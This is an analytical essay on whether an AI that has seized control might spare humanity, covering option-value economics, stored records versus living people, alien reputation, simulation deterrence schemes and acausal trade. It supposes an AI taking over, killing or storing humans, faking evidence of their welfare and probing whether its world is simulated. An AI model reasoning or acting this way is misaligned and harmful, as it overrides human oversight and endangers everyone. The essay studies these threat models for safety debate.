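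A preference for originals over copies does protect living humans if the AI values things that exist only while people do them. A recording preserves how a language sounded, but the language keeps changing only if people speak it. An AI that wanted human civilisation to continue, rather than to have a complete record of it, would need living communities or at least running uploads. There are about 7,000 living languages. Keeping a thousand speakers of each would take seven million people, which is less than a thousandth of the present population and roughly enough to fill the protected area described at the beginning. But the AI would need to have this rather specific preference, and humans are the only precedent for it.

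It also leaves open how the AI would treat the people it kept. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that people will live well under an AI only if it cares about them at least a little, since interest in what humans produce or represent won't make it look after them. The later history of laboratory chimpanzees fits this. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that most medical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, largely because scientists had other methods. Four years later, the National Institutes of Health said it would retire its last research chimpanzees. It had no more experiments for them, but it kept paying for their care at a sanctuary in Louisiana.

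## Could it pay an AI to keep humans in case they prove useful later?

In 2013, the US National Institutes of Health decided to keep up to 50 research chimpanzees in reserve. It had no experiments planned for them, but thought a new disease might one day require some. Hardly anyone asked to use the animals, and in 2015 the agency gave up the reserve and retired its last research chimpanzees.

An AI might keep humans for the same reason. It would only have to think that people might prove valuable and that it couldn't easily get them back once they were gone, even if it didn't like them, find them interesting or care about its own past. It's hard to say what the use would be. The AI might want to question people about where its own goals came from, or it might meet aliens who would pay for them. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open when one may learn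 more before having to make it.

### Forests and wild maize

The idea comes from economic work on irreversible damage to nature. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed much the same idea.

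The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a government can turn into farmland either now or later. Once cleared, the forest is gone for good. Nobody knows yet whether it contains valuable genetic information, but the government will find out before the later date. If it keeps the forest for now, there are four possible results.

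| What the government learns | Value if it then keeps the forest | Value if it then clears the forest |
|---|---|---|
| The forest is very valuable | 320 | 140 |
| The forest is not very valuable | 60 | 140 |

Suppose the two discoveries are equally likely. A promise to keep the forest for ever is worth the average of 320 and 60, which is 190. Waiting is worth the average of 320 and 140, which is 230, because the government can still clear the forest if it turns out to be worth little. If clearing it at once were worth 210, waiting would be the best choice, but a government that compared only the two permanent choices would clear the forest.

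Waiting has this extra worth only if the loss is irreversible, the value is uncertain, and the decision maker learns something in time to act on it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing a decision would gain nothing without learning. Fisher also points out that the result doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even an AI that cared only about average outcomes would have this reason to wait.

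Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) applies the theory to a wild relative of maize that botanists found in the mountains of western Mexico. The plant grows back every year without replanting and is immune to several major maize viruses. Ploughing up the area would have destroyed it. Using partly invented figures, the paper assumes only a 25 per cent chance that keeping the land wild will bring any benefit. The expected future benefit is $0.76 billion from keeping the land wild and $3.11 billion from developing it. The option value is still $328 million, so development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

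It can make sense to keep something for now even if one will probably get rid of it later, so an AI could expect humans to prove useless and still keep them for a while. But the value of keeping an option open usually matters only when the other considerations are fairly evenly balanced. A study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but that ordinary questions about what forests are worth mattered considerably more.

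### The calculation for humans

Suppose that keeping humans costs an AI *c* in each of two periods, and that with probability *p* they prove to be worth *V* in the second. If the AI will learn at the start of the second period whether they are useful, it pays *c* once and pays again only if they are. Keeping them is then worth

−*c* + *p*(*V* − *c*).

If the AI will learn nothing and has to commit itself to both periods, keeping them is worth

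*pV* − 2*c*.

Let *c* be 1 and *V* be 100. These numbers, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrations, not estimates. Without learning, the AI should keep humans only if *p* is above 2 per cent. With learning, the threshold falls to 1/99, or just over 1 per cent. If *p* is 1.5 per cent, keeping humans gives the AI an expected gain of 0.485 with learning and an expected loss of 0.5 without it.

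Finding out helps only if it happens soon enough. If the AI had to keep people for ten periods before finding out, the probability that they would prove useful would have to be above 10 per cent. If it had to keep them for a hundred periods, it wouldn't do so even if it were certain they would, because it would spend 100 to gain 99.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that developing the land teaches nobody anything about its wild plants. But an AI's expansion might teach it what humans are good for. If it expected to discover this by exploring space, holding back to protect them would slow its learning.

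### How many humans?

Option value is a reason to avoid losing something for good, but not necessarily a reason to keep all of it. In *What to Preserve?*, the economist Weitzman (1993) asked which of the world's fifteen crane species would be the greatest loss to diversity. The answer depends on how different a species is from the ones that survive. The genetic distance between Eurasian and hooded cranes is 7 units, compared with 336 between Eurasian and black crowned cranes. Losing one of two identical populations would not reduce diversity at all.

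People are not identical, but the eight-billionth person would add little variety, and an AI could let the population shrink and rebuild it later. The surviving flock of wild whooping cranes, for example, grew from sixteen birds in 1941 to about 150 by the time Weitzman wrote. The theory doesn't favour keeping everyone either. Fisher and Hanemann proved that learning favours preservation when the choice is all or nothing, but they could not prove it in general, and an AI could choose to keep any number of people.

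Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, later turned the question into a rule for ranking species when there isn't enough money to save them all. Each species gets the score

*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*,

where *D* is its distinctiveness, *U* is any other value it has, Δ*P* is how much a project would improve its chance of survival, and *C* is the project's cost. Humans might score well with an AI, even if *U* were zero. Nothing else on Earth has a civilisation, they might be sure to die without protection, and protecting them would take few resources. The AI would still need some reason to value distinctiveness, though, and the possibility of an unknown use is one such reason.

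Less obviously, Weitzman's theory can favour helping a species that is already nearly safe over an endangered one, which is bad for humans. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) gives the example of two species whose chances of survival are 99 per cent and 1 per cent. Noah can raise either chance by one percentage point for the same money. He should help the safer species, because that protects both its unique genes and the genes the two species share. Helping the endangered species mostly protects its unique genes, because the shared ones will almost certainly survive anyway.

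Much of what an AI could learn from humans would also be available without them. It would still have their books, films, medical records and genome sequences, and it would have been trained on a great deal of their writing. Keeping people alive would let it learn only what was missing from those sources.

Humans would also be harder to keep than a collection of samples. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) notes that Weitzman's rule suits a gene bank or a zoo better than a natural habitat, because it ignores how species depend on each other. Sometimes the best way to save a predator is to protect its prey. To keep people living as they do now, an AI would also have to keep their crops, their gut bacteria and enough people to run a hospital.

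### Living people or a stored record

So far the comparison has been between living humans and none. An AI could instead store a record of them, such as brain scans, genomes or frozen tissue. Suppose that the record keeps a share *r* of humanity's possible value and costs *s*, and that *c* is now the whole cost of keeping people alive. Living people are worth *pV* − *c* to the AI, and the record is worth *rpV* − *s*. Keeping people alive is therefore the better choice only if

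*pV*(1 − *r*) > *c* − *s*.

All quantities here are shares of the resources the AI could ever have. Let *c* be a billionth and *s* a trillionth, in line with the rough estimates given earlier for preserving the Earth and for keeping people only as uploads. Let *pV* be one part in ten million, as it would be if humans had one chance in 10,000 of proving to be worth a thousandth of everything. Keeping people alive then takes resources equal to about 1 per cent of what the AI expects to gain from them. The AI should switch to the record once it preserves more than about 99 per cent of their value. This threshold changes a lot if *pV* changes.

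| Expected value of humans (*pV*) | A record is better if it keeps more than |
|---|---|
| 1 part in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 part in 10 million | 99% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 90% |
| 1 part in a billion | 0.1% |

A record that let the AI rebuild people would keep nearly all their value, so even a threshold of 99 per cent may not be safe. Such a record would also remove one of the three conditions for option value, because the loss of living humans would no longer be irreversible. The OECD chapter notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. A cleared forest may grow back with different ecological features, and scientists may one day be able to re-create extinct species.

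In a 2025 forum discussion of AI takeover, one participant argued that stored copies of humans would keep more options open than a living population. An AI could run the copies on computers, or give them bodies again and rebuild the solar system around them. It would lose only the uses that required an unbroken history, which the participant thought would be an oddly specific thing to insist on. If this is right, *r* is greater than 1, and no choice of numbers makes keeping living humans the better option. The argument has some force because a living population changes. After a million years, an AI with good records could still produce people from the 2020s, while an AI with only their descendants could not.

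Another participant thought the difference between *c* and *s* would be small, because scanning everyone might delay the AI's expansion about as much as moving everyone into shelters. If the AI gave up a trillionth for a record and only ten times that to keep people alive, the threshold in the main example would rise from 99 per cent to 99.991 per cent. Even a small defect in the record would then be a reason to keep the people.

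An AI could also keep both living humans and records of them. But *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value*, which models species as investments with uncertain returns, finds that a pool of species is worth less when their values rise and fall together. Humans and records of humans are an extreme case, since most discoveries that made one valuable would make the other valuable too. Living people would add something only if the AI found a use for them that records couldn't serve.

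### What a record could leave out

People have argued over a similar plan for other species. Sayre's *The Alexandrian Library of Life* describes a 1992 proposal for a "frozen zoo" by Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer. Benford compared biologists to a reader in the ancient library of Alexandria who notices that it is on fire. With no time to pick out the works of Aristotle, the reader should throw scrolls into a basket at random. Benford argued that biologists should likewise freeze samples of as many threatened species as possible, and leave it to later scientists to study or revive them.

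Sayre objects that a living species can't be copied like a text. If anything, it is more like a set of handwritten manuscripts, each a little different, than a printed book, where one copy is enough. For the same reason, a few thousand brain scans would leave out much of humanity. The objection is weaker if the AI scanned everyone, since it would then have a record of each person.

Even a complete record would leave out the songs, jokes and religions that people would have invented later. But an AI might get something similar by running uploads, which wouldn't need farmland.

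A record might also be harder to authenticate. Anyone can make up a file, so a population with an unbroken history is better evidence of what humans were like. But an AI that remembers making the scans would need that evidence only to convince somebody else, and a superintelligence that could forge a record could probably manufacture a population as well.

Unknown uses are a better reason to keep living people, because an AI that kept only records would have to decide what to record before it knew what it would need. The quagga, a relative of the zebra, died out in 1883. A century later, scientists extracted DNA from a quagga skin in a German museum. The museum's original curators could not have known that DNA existed, and even an accurate painting of the animal would not have preserved it. An AI that scanned brains in great detail might similarly fail to record something that later mattered,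 perhaps in the rest of the body or in how people affect one another.

But the quagga skin came from a dead animal, and an AI worried about gaps in its scans could also freeze several million human bodies, which would cover many of the uses it hadn't thought of. In the main example, living humans are worth keeping only if more than 1 per cent of their possible value depends on their staying alive throughout. An AI that had just taken over might reasonably believe that, but it would be much harder to believe after a century of studying them.

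Sayre also warns that people may stop protecting habitats if they believe that archived genomes have already saved the species living there. An AI could make the same mistake and let humans die out because it had archived scans of them. If it later found that the scans were missing something, it would have no humans left to scan again.

### If humans are dangerous

People already keep the smallpox virus, despite its danger, in case it proves useful. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus in guarded freezers. Governments have repeatedly postponed destroying it, partly because scientists might need it to develop drugs and vaccines. The laboratories can keep it for that purpose without letting it circulate.

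An AI that feared humans might treat them in the same way, since people in storage can't build a rival superintelligence. Let *h* be the loss the AI expects from the danger that living people pose. They are now the better choice only if

*pV*(1 − *r*) > *c* + *h* − *s*.

If living people had a one in ten million chance of causing the AI to lose everything, *h* would be one part in ten million. In the main example, that would cancel the AI's entire expected gain from them. The AI could reduce the danger by watching people closely and denying them computers, but that would increase *c*, and some possible uses might depend on people being free.

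Danger also weakens the general case for waiting, which is strongest when only one of the choices is permanent. The OECD chapter discusses global warming as a case where both are permanent. A country that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible too. An AI that waited to see whether humans were useful would lose some galaxies forever, and it might not be able to undo the harm if people built a rival while it waited.

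The case for keeping the smallpox virus has weakened. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had built the related horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Since the genetic sequence of smallpox is public, scientists could probably rebuild it in the same way, so a record of the sequence may now be almost as good as the virus itself.

### When the AI has learned enough

Keeping humans in case they prove useful loses its value once the AI has nothing left to learn about their usefulness. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that humans have some use, and that if they do, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding that use in any given century. Keeping people for a century takes 1 unit of resources, and finding the use is worth 100 units.

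| Centuries without a discovery | Chance that humans have a use | Average gain from one more century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.7 |

After three centuries, keeping people for another century would bring the AI less value than the resources it used, so the AI would stop. The people would have done nothing wrong, but the AI would have looked for long enough without finding a use for them, as the National Institutes of Health did with its reserve of chimpanzees.

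This example probably makes expiry look more dangerous than it is, because it spreads the AI's losses evenly over time. By the earlier estimates, nearly all of the loss comes at the start, from the delay to the AI's expansion. Leaving the Earth its sunlight after that takes less than one part in 10³⁰ of what the AI could reach. Even one chance in a trillion that humans were worth a billionth of everything would justify giving up so little. The same reasoning applies to the comparison with a record. Once the AI had accepted the delay, it would gain almost nothing by replacing living people with scans, unless the people were dangerous or it wanted the Earth for something else.

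The early years would therefore matter most. People would be most in the AI's way then, but it would also know least about them, so keeping them in case they proved useful would be worth most. This lack of knowledge is a better argument for keeping people than any particular use anyone has suggested for them, though it would be much weaker if the AI could scan people quickly and thoroughly.

### Keeping people is not caring for them

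An AI that kept humans only as a reserve would want them to stay usable, but it might not care whether they were happy. If it didn't know how it would use them, it would have a reason to keep them unchanged. It might forbid new medicines, new machines and migration between countries, because these could change them. If storing people counted as keeping them alive, it might store everyone instead.

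The AI would benefit from treating people well only if the eventual use required them to be healthy and contented. Some uses would, such as showing a visitor how kindly the AI had behaved. Others might be like the experiments the chimpanzees were being kept for. People in such a reserve could be much worse off once the AI found a use for them than in the centuries before, so they would be safest if it always expected to find one but never did.

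## Could aliens, simulators or other worlds give an AI a reason to spare humans?

An AI with no use for humans might still spare them because of how others would respond. It might one day meet aliens who care how it treated its makers. Its world might be a simulation run by someone who rewards restraint. Or people in other worlds, where humanity kept control of its AI, might offer something in return for the survival of people in this one. The AI could have a reason to spare humans even if none of these outsiders existed, as long as it thought that they might, and that they would offer more for living humans than it would give up by keeping them.

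### A market for humans

In a note to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Soares and Yudkowsky describe the most plausible way they know of for humanity to live on after an AI takeover. The AI keeps records of the people who once lived, and its probes spread from star to star until they meet aliens with a superintelligence of their own. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and use it to run digital humans for their own purposes. These digital humans could debate whether everyone had technically died.

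Nothing in this story protects living people, because the AI can sell the same file to every buyer it meets, and a file is easier to preserve than a population. The AI might have to preserve it for a very long time. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues have proposed that expanding civilisations are rare, and so young that the light from their expansion has not reached Earth. If so, an AI from Earth might travel for hundreds of millions of years before meeting one.

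Making the records could also take time, and by Ord's figures, each second of delay puts more than 6,000 stars out of reach. An AI that had to pause for a day to scan everybody would lose over 500 million stars, so it would need to expect at least that much in return for the records. If it could scan people without slowing down, almost any return would be enough.

Soares expects ordinary sales of this kind to matter more than simulators or other worlds. He points out that the buyers could include humans who had kept control of their own AI. They could ask every AI they met whether it had saved a copy of its makers, and offer it a star in exchange. An AI that foresaw such offers would have a reason to save copies. But other buyers might want humans for reasons that humans would not like.

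### A reputation among aliens

Living humans would be worth more to the AI if aliens judged it by how it had treated its makers. A writer on an AI safety forum calls the policy of sparing them "preserve progenitors". The AI doesn't know how strong the aliens will be or what rules they follow. Some may have AIs loyal to their own makers, and those AIs might attack or refuse to deal with one that had exterminated the species that built it. Sparing humans also keeps the AI's options open, which gives a cautious AI a further reason to hold back.

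Philosophers have proposed several theories of rational choice, and the strength of this argument depends partly on which one the AI follows.

| Theory | Rule | Why the AI might spare humans | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Choose the act that causes the best results | Aliens may find out how humans fared, and act on it | Nobody will find out, or nobody will care |
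| Evidential decision theory | Choose the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen | Restraint would be good news about how other AIs behave | Ruthlessness might be good news too, if ruthless AIs tend to survive |
| Functional decision theory | Choose as if settling what every agent that reasons the same way will do | If it spares the weak, so will similar AIs, some of them stronger than it is | The AIs it meets may reason differently |

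Functional decision theory offers the most hope, and it could explain why an AI would follow Good's rule about how to treat inferiors. Soares warns against reading too much kindness into it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. A functional decision theorist cooperates with a player whose choice depends on its own. It betrays a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing either way. Humans in an AI's power are much like the rock. The theory would help them only if some stronger party's behaviour depended on how the AI treated them.

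Aliens or simulators who might reward an AI for sparing humans would need to know how the humans had fared, and the AI could lie. It could alter people's brains so that they always smiled for visitors, or kill everyone and fabricate the evidence. Aliens clever enough to expect this would ignore whatever the AI showed them, so the AI would gain nothing by keeping real people. The writer who set out the argument admits to having no strong answer.

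If keeping humans alive takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, even a ruthless AI would do it to gain a good reputation, so humanity's survival wouldn't show that the AI was trustworthy. Lavish treatment would be better evidence, but the AI would need a stronger motive to provide it.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that superintelligences may have better ways to establish trust, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI that both trust. How one of them treated its makers long ago would then hardly matter. The defender of "preserve progenitors" replies that an AI would be foolish to open its mind to a stranger who might be stronger, and that the stranger might display a false mind. This is a reasonable worry, but if aliens can't trust what an AI shows them of its own mind, they have little reason to trust what it shows them of its humans.

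### Nelson's promise

Simulators would be running the world in which the AI acted, so they would not have to rely on its account of itself. Rolf Nelson based a proposal on this in 2007, in a message to a mailing list about superintelligence. In his scenario, either a friendly AI or a rogue one appears in 2040. The rogue AI wants only to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do it.

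Nelson suggested making a public promise decades in advance. If a friendly AI was built instead of a rogue one, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that could have been built, with the same beliefs and the same apparent surroundings, and let the copy decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy set out to do so, he would switch it off with its calculation unfinished. If it spared humanity, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet and could not tell whether it was the original or the copy. Nelson also made a second promise, in case the first was badly designed. He would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as though he had made that one.

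The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a human version in 2004. Dr Evil, safe in his base on the Moon, learns that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of the base and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr Evil ought to surrender, since for all he knows he is the duplicate. In his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson notes that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion, and guesses that Elga would not really have given in.

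Nelson called his scheme a possible last line of defence and listed six ways it could go wrong. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world was real, or it might have evolved to behave as if it were. It might create many simulated copies of itself. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation. He thought people would have to be pretty lucky for the scheme to work, but that it might be worth trying because so much was at stake.

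Bostrom later named the general idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI is captured if it suspects that it is in a simulation and therefore tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. *Message to Any Future AI*, by the futurist Alexey Turchin, makes the case directly to the AI. It argues that simulators are probably testing the AI's benevolence towards humans, and that there may be any number of nested simulations, so an AI that broke out of one could not be sure that it had reached the real world.

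Nelson's version works best on an AI with a modest goal, such as completing a calculation. A simulated machine can complete the calculation just as well as a real one, so the threat of interruption gives the AI some reason to spare humans. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might count only real paperclips. It would then not care what happened in the simulation, and might as well act as if its world were real.

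### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), by David Matolcsi, proposes avoiding this problem by rewarding the AI outside the simulation. Suppose that humans build a superintelligence that shares their aims and spread through space with it. They use a small part of what they gain to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations a misaligned AI takes over, and the humans outside watch what it does next.

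To pass, the AI has to prevent the creation of dangerous rivals and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, it gets ten real planets to use for anything except torture. If it fails, or starts by investigating whether it is in a simulation, the best it can hope for is a computer to live on.

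A paperclip maximiser can work out whether to accept. Let *q* be the probability that it is in a simulation. If the world is real, sparing humans costs it one planet. If the world is a simulation, the simulated Earth is worth nothing to it, and sparing humans earns it ten real planets. It should therefore spare them if

10*q* > 1 − *q*,

which means if *q* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. More generally, if sparing humans costs *c* and the simulators pay *g*, the AI should accept when *q* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*). A payment of 1,000 planets would lower the threshold to 1 in 1,001.

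*Alignment by default* extends this reasoning to very small probabilities. It compares the chance that simulators are testing the AI with the Earth's share of the Sun's light, about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. If the AI had as much to lose by failing the test as it could gain from the whole Sun, a probability slightly above that share would be enough to justify sparing humans. But at such long odds, many other remote possibilities matter just as much. A commenter on the essay mentions the chance that surviving humans would build a rival AI, and the chance of some disaster during the extra time the AI would take to enclose the Sun. A one-in-a-hundred-million risk of this kind could easily outweigh a one-in-a-billion chance of a reward from simulators.

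Matolcsi's bargain does not depend on such tiny probabilities, since successful civilisations can choose how many simulations to run. In the discussion under his essay, he gives an example in which half of all civilisations keep control of their AI and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over should think it two-thirds likely that its world is a simulation. If only one civilisation in a hundred kept control and it ran ten simulations, there would be 10 simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, and the AI would put *q* at 10/109, still just above 1/11.

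Sparing humans would probably harm the AI's interests mainly by delaying its expansion. The AI would lose far more than a planet that way, so an offer of ten planets would not persuade it. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could find out what the AI expected to lose and promise it considerably more. If a civilisation gave each of ten simulated AIs ten times what it would lose from a month's delay, it would give away less than two billionths of its resources. Delay might also let aliens claim space first, but even then Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year.

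His own offer would give an AI ten planets for leaving humanity unharmed, with deductions for the people killed during the takeover. An AI that kept only some people alive in freedom, or only ran them as uploads, would get two. The deductions might not save many lives, because an AI racing to seize power before its rivals would give up a few planets if using weapons of mass destruction improved its chances. The bargain therefore mainly protects the people who survive the takeover.

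An AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish a large but limited task, would be easier to influence. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human aims, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly.

### Would the AI believe it?

Soares thinks an AI would recognise the real world when it reached it, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. An AI could test for this with problems whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find, such as factoring certain enormous numbers. It could also make brilliant trades on the stock market and see whether prices reacted as they would if millions of real people were trading.

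These tests would expose a simulation built with 2020s computers, but they seem much less likely to expose one built by a civilisation that controls whole galaxies. Such a civilisation could factor the number itself or tamper with the AI's thoughts about the result. *Alignment by default* argues that simulators would want to know whether the AI would stay harmless after it found evidence that its world was real, because a real AI will find such evidence. An AI that might be in their test therefore has a reason to ignore the evidence.

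The simulators' goals are harder to guess. Commenters on *Alignment by default* suggest that the simulators might be testing whether an AI will kill its creators or how well it designs a Dyson sphere, or they might be choosing a character for a video game. Soares asks why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans rather than for being good at achieving its own goals.

Simulators who would reward neither choice don't affect the comparison, however many there are, but those who would reward the AI for using up the Earth do. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its simulators will give it ten planets for sparing humans, a 15 per cent chance that they will give it ten for using up the Earth, and a 65 per cent chance that its world is real. Sparing humans is then worth an average of 0.2 × 10, or 2 planets, and using up the Earth is worth 0.15 × 10 + 0.65 × 1, or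 2.15. The AI would use up the Earth, even though the chance of a reward for sparing humans is well above 1 in 11, the break-even point if the only alternative were that its world is real.

Matolcsi replies that the descendants of humans, or of their AIs, have the most obvious reason to simulate this moment in Earth's history, and that descendants who share human aims have at least as good a reason as those who don't. Friendly simulators are therefore a natural guess, but nobody has ever observed the circumstances of such beings, and the example shows that the guess needs to be right by a fair margin.

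### Who pays

The same bargain can work even if everyone knows which world they are in, through acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties that cannot communicate but each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Here, people in worlds where humanity kept control give some AIs what they want, and AIs in worlds where humanity lost control spare their humans. Matolcsi considers this basically the same as his own proposal, but he finds it easier to avoid mistakes when thinking about simulations.

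The example with a hundred civilisations shows why they are equivalent. One civilisation keeps control, runs ten simulations and gives away 100 planets in total. The other 99 lose control, and in each of them an AI gives up one planet, the Earth. The survivors have bought 99 Earths for 100 planets. If a share *s* of all worlds succeed, and each of them pays out *T* planets, the AIs come out ahead on average when

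*sT* > (1 − *s*)*c*.

The AIs as a group gain slightly, and the people in the failed worlds get their planet without giving anything in return, but the survivors provide everything the other two groups gain. As Matolcsi acknowledges, the survivors give up planets they could have filled with "wonder and joy". For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing across all worlds, this is a bad deal.

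It is also unclear why the survivors should give up any planets, since by the time they are rich, nothing they do can cause an AI in another world to behave differently. A survivor who followed causal decision theory and had made no promise would keep the planets, but an AI that could predict this would have no reason to spare anyone. A survivor who followed functional decision theory would give them up, reasoning that the choice also determines what the AI correctly predicts. In the version with simulations, the AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory and only has to think that its world may be simulated.

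### Seventy-five lucky events

Before Matolcsi wrote, Soares had argued that decision theory "does not imply that we get to have nice things". Much of his argument was against weaker schemes, such as promising an AI a fraction of the universe that it could take anyway. When others put the stronger scheme to him, he accepted that humans in worlds where they succeeded might be able to compensate AIs for sparing humans in worlds where they failed, but he doubted that enough successful worlds exist.

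His argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world divides into branches whenever a quantum event can go more than one way. Each branch has a weight that corresponds to its probability. Someone may give humanity a 20 per cent chance only because they don't know how hard the problem is, and humanity could still succeed in far less than 20 per cent of the branches that start from today. If the outcome is already more or less settled, success might require a long run of lucky quantum events, and the weight of the successful branches halves with each one.

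The table shows what the survivors could get by trading away everything they owned. It is based on Ord's figure of at least 10²¹ reachable stars and the assumption that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount.

| Lucky even-odds events needed | Surviving worlds' share of the weight | What they could buy for the others | Delay this would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10¹⁸ stars | 5 million years |
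| 30 | 1 in a billion | 900 billion stars | 5 years |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 900,000 stars | 2 minutes |
| 75 | 3 in 10²³ | A fortieth of a star | 4 millionths of a second |

In Soares's illustration of 75 events, the survivors could not trade for even one star. They could compensate for a month's delay only if they needed no more than 35 such events. If they were willing to give up only one part in ten million of their resources, the limit would be 12.

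Matolcsi thinks the chance is far higher. He also questions starting the count from the present, since branches that separated 200 years ago contain people similar enough to make the same bargain, and some of them may have handled AI much better. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that quantum chance affects who is born. If fifty years of such chance could change humanity's prospects by only a few parts in 10²³, people working on AI safety would have to accept that no single person's work could matter more than that.

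Soares answers that going further back brings in more survivors but also more failed worlds for them to rescue, and that the survivors would care less about people less like themselves. This part of the dispute is factual and depends on how easily small accidents could have changed the outcome and how hard it is to align AI. Both questions have definite answers, but nobody knows them, and decision theory can't provide them.

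### Which AI to pay

Soares also objects that survivors wouldn't know which AI had killed everyone in the failed worlds. One AI might want paperclips and another might want giant gold obelisks. Survivors who prepared an offer for every possible AI would have very little to offer each one.

In Matolcsi's version, the simulators don't need to copy the real AI's goals. They simulate an AI that wants obelisks and, if it spares its humans, give it planets on which to build obelisks. A real AI that wants paperclips still can't tell whether it is in some other simulation, so it has the same reason to spare its humans.

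Soares was not persuaded, because he thought there were so many possible AIs, with so many possible histories, that simulators would be extremely unlikely to pick any particular one. He argued that an AI that looks at its own detailed history should therefore conclude that it is real. Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know which histories the real world was likely to produce either, so the details of its history count equally against its being real and its being simulated. Each of them was ready to bet $100 that independent judges would agree with him.

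This disagreement is about how a mind should work out where it probably is, not about physics or decision theory. Matolcsi's reply seems right for an AI that knows no more than the simulators about which histories are likely. He concedes that humans would be in trouble if the AI knew more than the simulators, but he sees no reason for a young AI to know more than a civilisation that had conquered the universe.

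### Insurance against a known disaster

Greenblatt thinks of the arrangement as insurance. Civilisations that look about equally competent could agree that those which keep control of their AI will rescue those which don't. He argues that even if keeping control turned out to be very hard, more than one in a thousand should still succeed, and that they would easily have enough resources to rescue the rest.

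Soares compared this to a cancer insurance pool, which wouldn't admit a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before ever smoking, and that the other children would have welcomed another member. Humanity is in the child's position because it doesn't yet know whether it will end up rich or extinct.

Here the dispute is about decision theory. Someone who hasn't worked out a distant digit of pi may want to accept a bet on it, and functional decision theory can recommend paying even after they have worked out the digit and lost. Greenblatt treats the difficulty of alignment in the same way. On this view, it may already be settled that civilisations like ours fail, but they can still make the bargain they would have wanted before finding out.

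Soares accepts such reasoning for digits of pi, but not for a fact so closely tied to how well a civilisation thinks. A competent civilisation would have to choose its policy without using the knowledge that it is competent. Soares compares this to a contract that is void if anyone reads the small print. One participant replied that the survivors' superintelligence would make the deal, and that its ability to reason does not depend on how foolish its makers were. That answer removes part of the difficulty, but there is no accepted theory of exactly which facts an agent should ignore.

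Even if Greenblatt is right about the theory, the amounts he and Soares discuss are small. Soares considers a case where the survivors spend a millionth of their resources, one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the AI discounts this by another factor of a thousand because of distance, transaction costs and competing offers. Each failed world then gets a trillionth. By the earlier estimates, that would compensate the AI for less than two days' delay, which might be enough to scan human brains but not to preserve a living population. Without the AI's discount, it would compensate for several years.

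Soares argues that a sophisticated AI would ignore threats, because agents that give in to them attract more. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten an AI with torture, partly because the AI might be able to suffer, but says he is making an offer. That is plausible for a paperclip maximiser, since the simulations can only bring it more paperclips. An AI that cares about how its own copies fare might see it differently, because somebody would be creating copies of it and switching off those that disobeyed, which Soares would call a threat.

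### Would the survivors want to pay?

Even if every question of fact and theory were settled in humanity's favour, the survivors might still prefer to keep their planets rather than use them to bribe an AI somewhere else. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, because people gain from being together. He adds that anyone who wants more flourishing civilisations can create them most easily in a world where humans already control a friendly superintelligence.

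This is a disagreement about values, and Matolcsi needs to persuade only a small minority. Many people would give up a few spare planets to save their friends' children in another world, even if those planets could support a larger number of new people. He says he would contribute from his own share. He also complains that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children could lower the risk by promising to spend a billionth of humanity's future resources this way. He thinks those who refuse should admit that the children are not their main concern.

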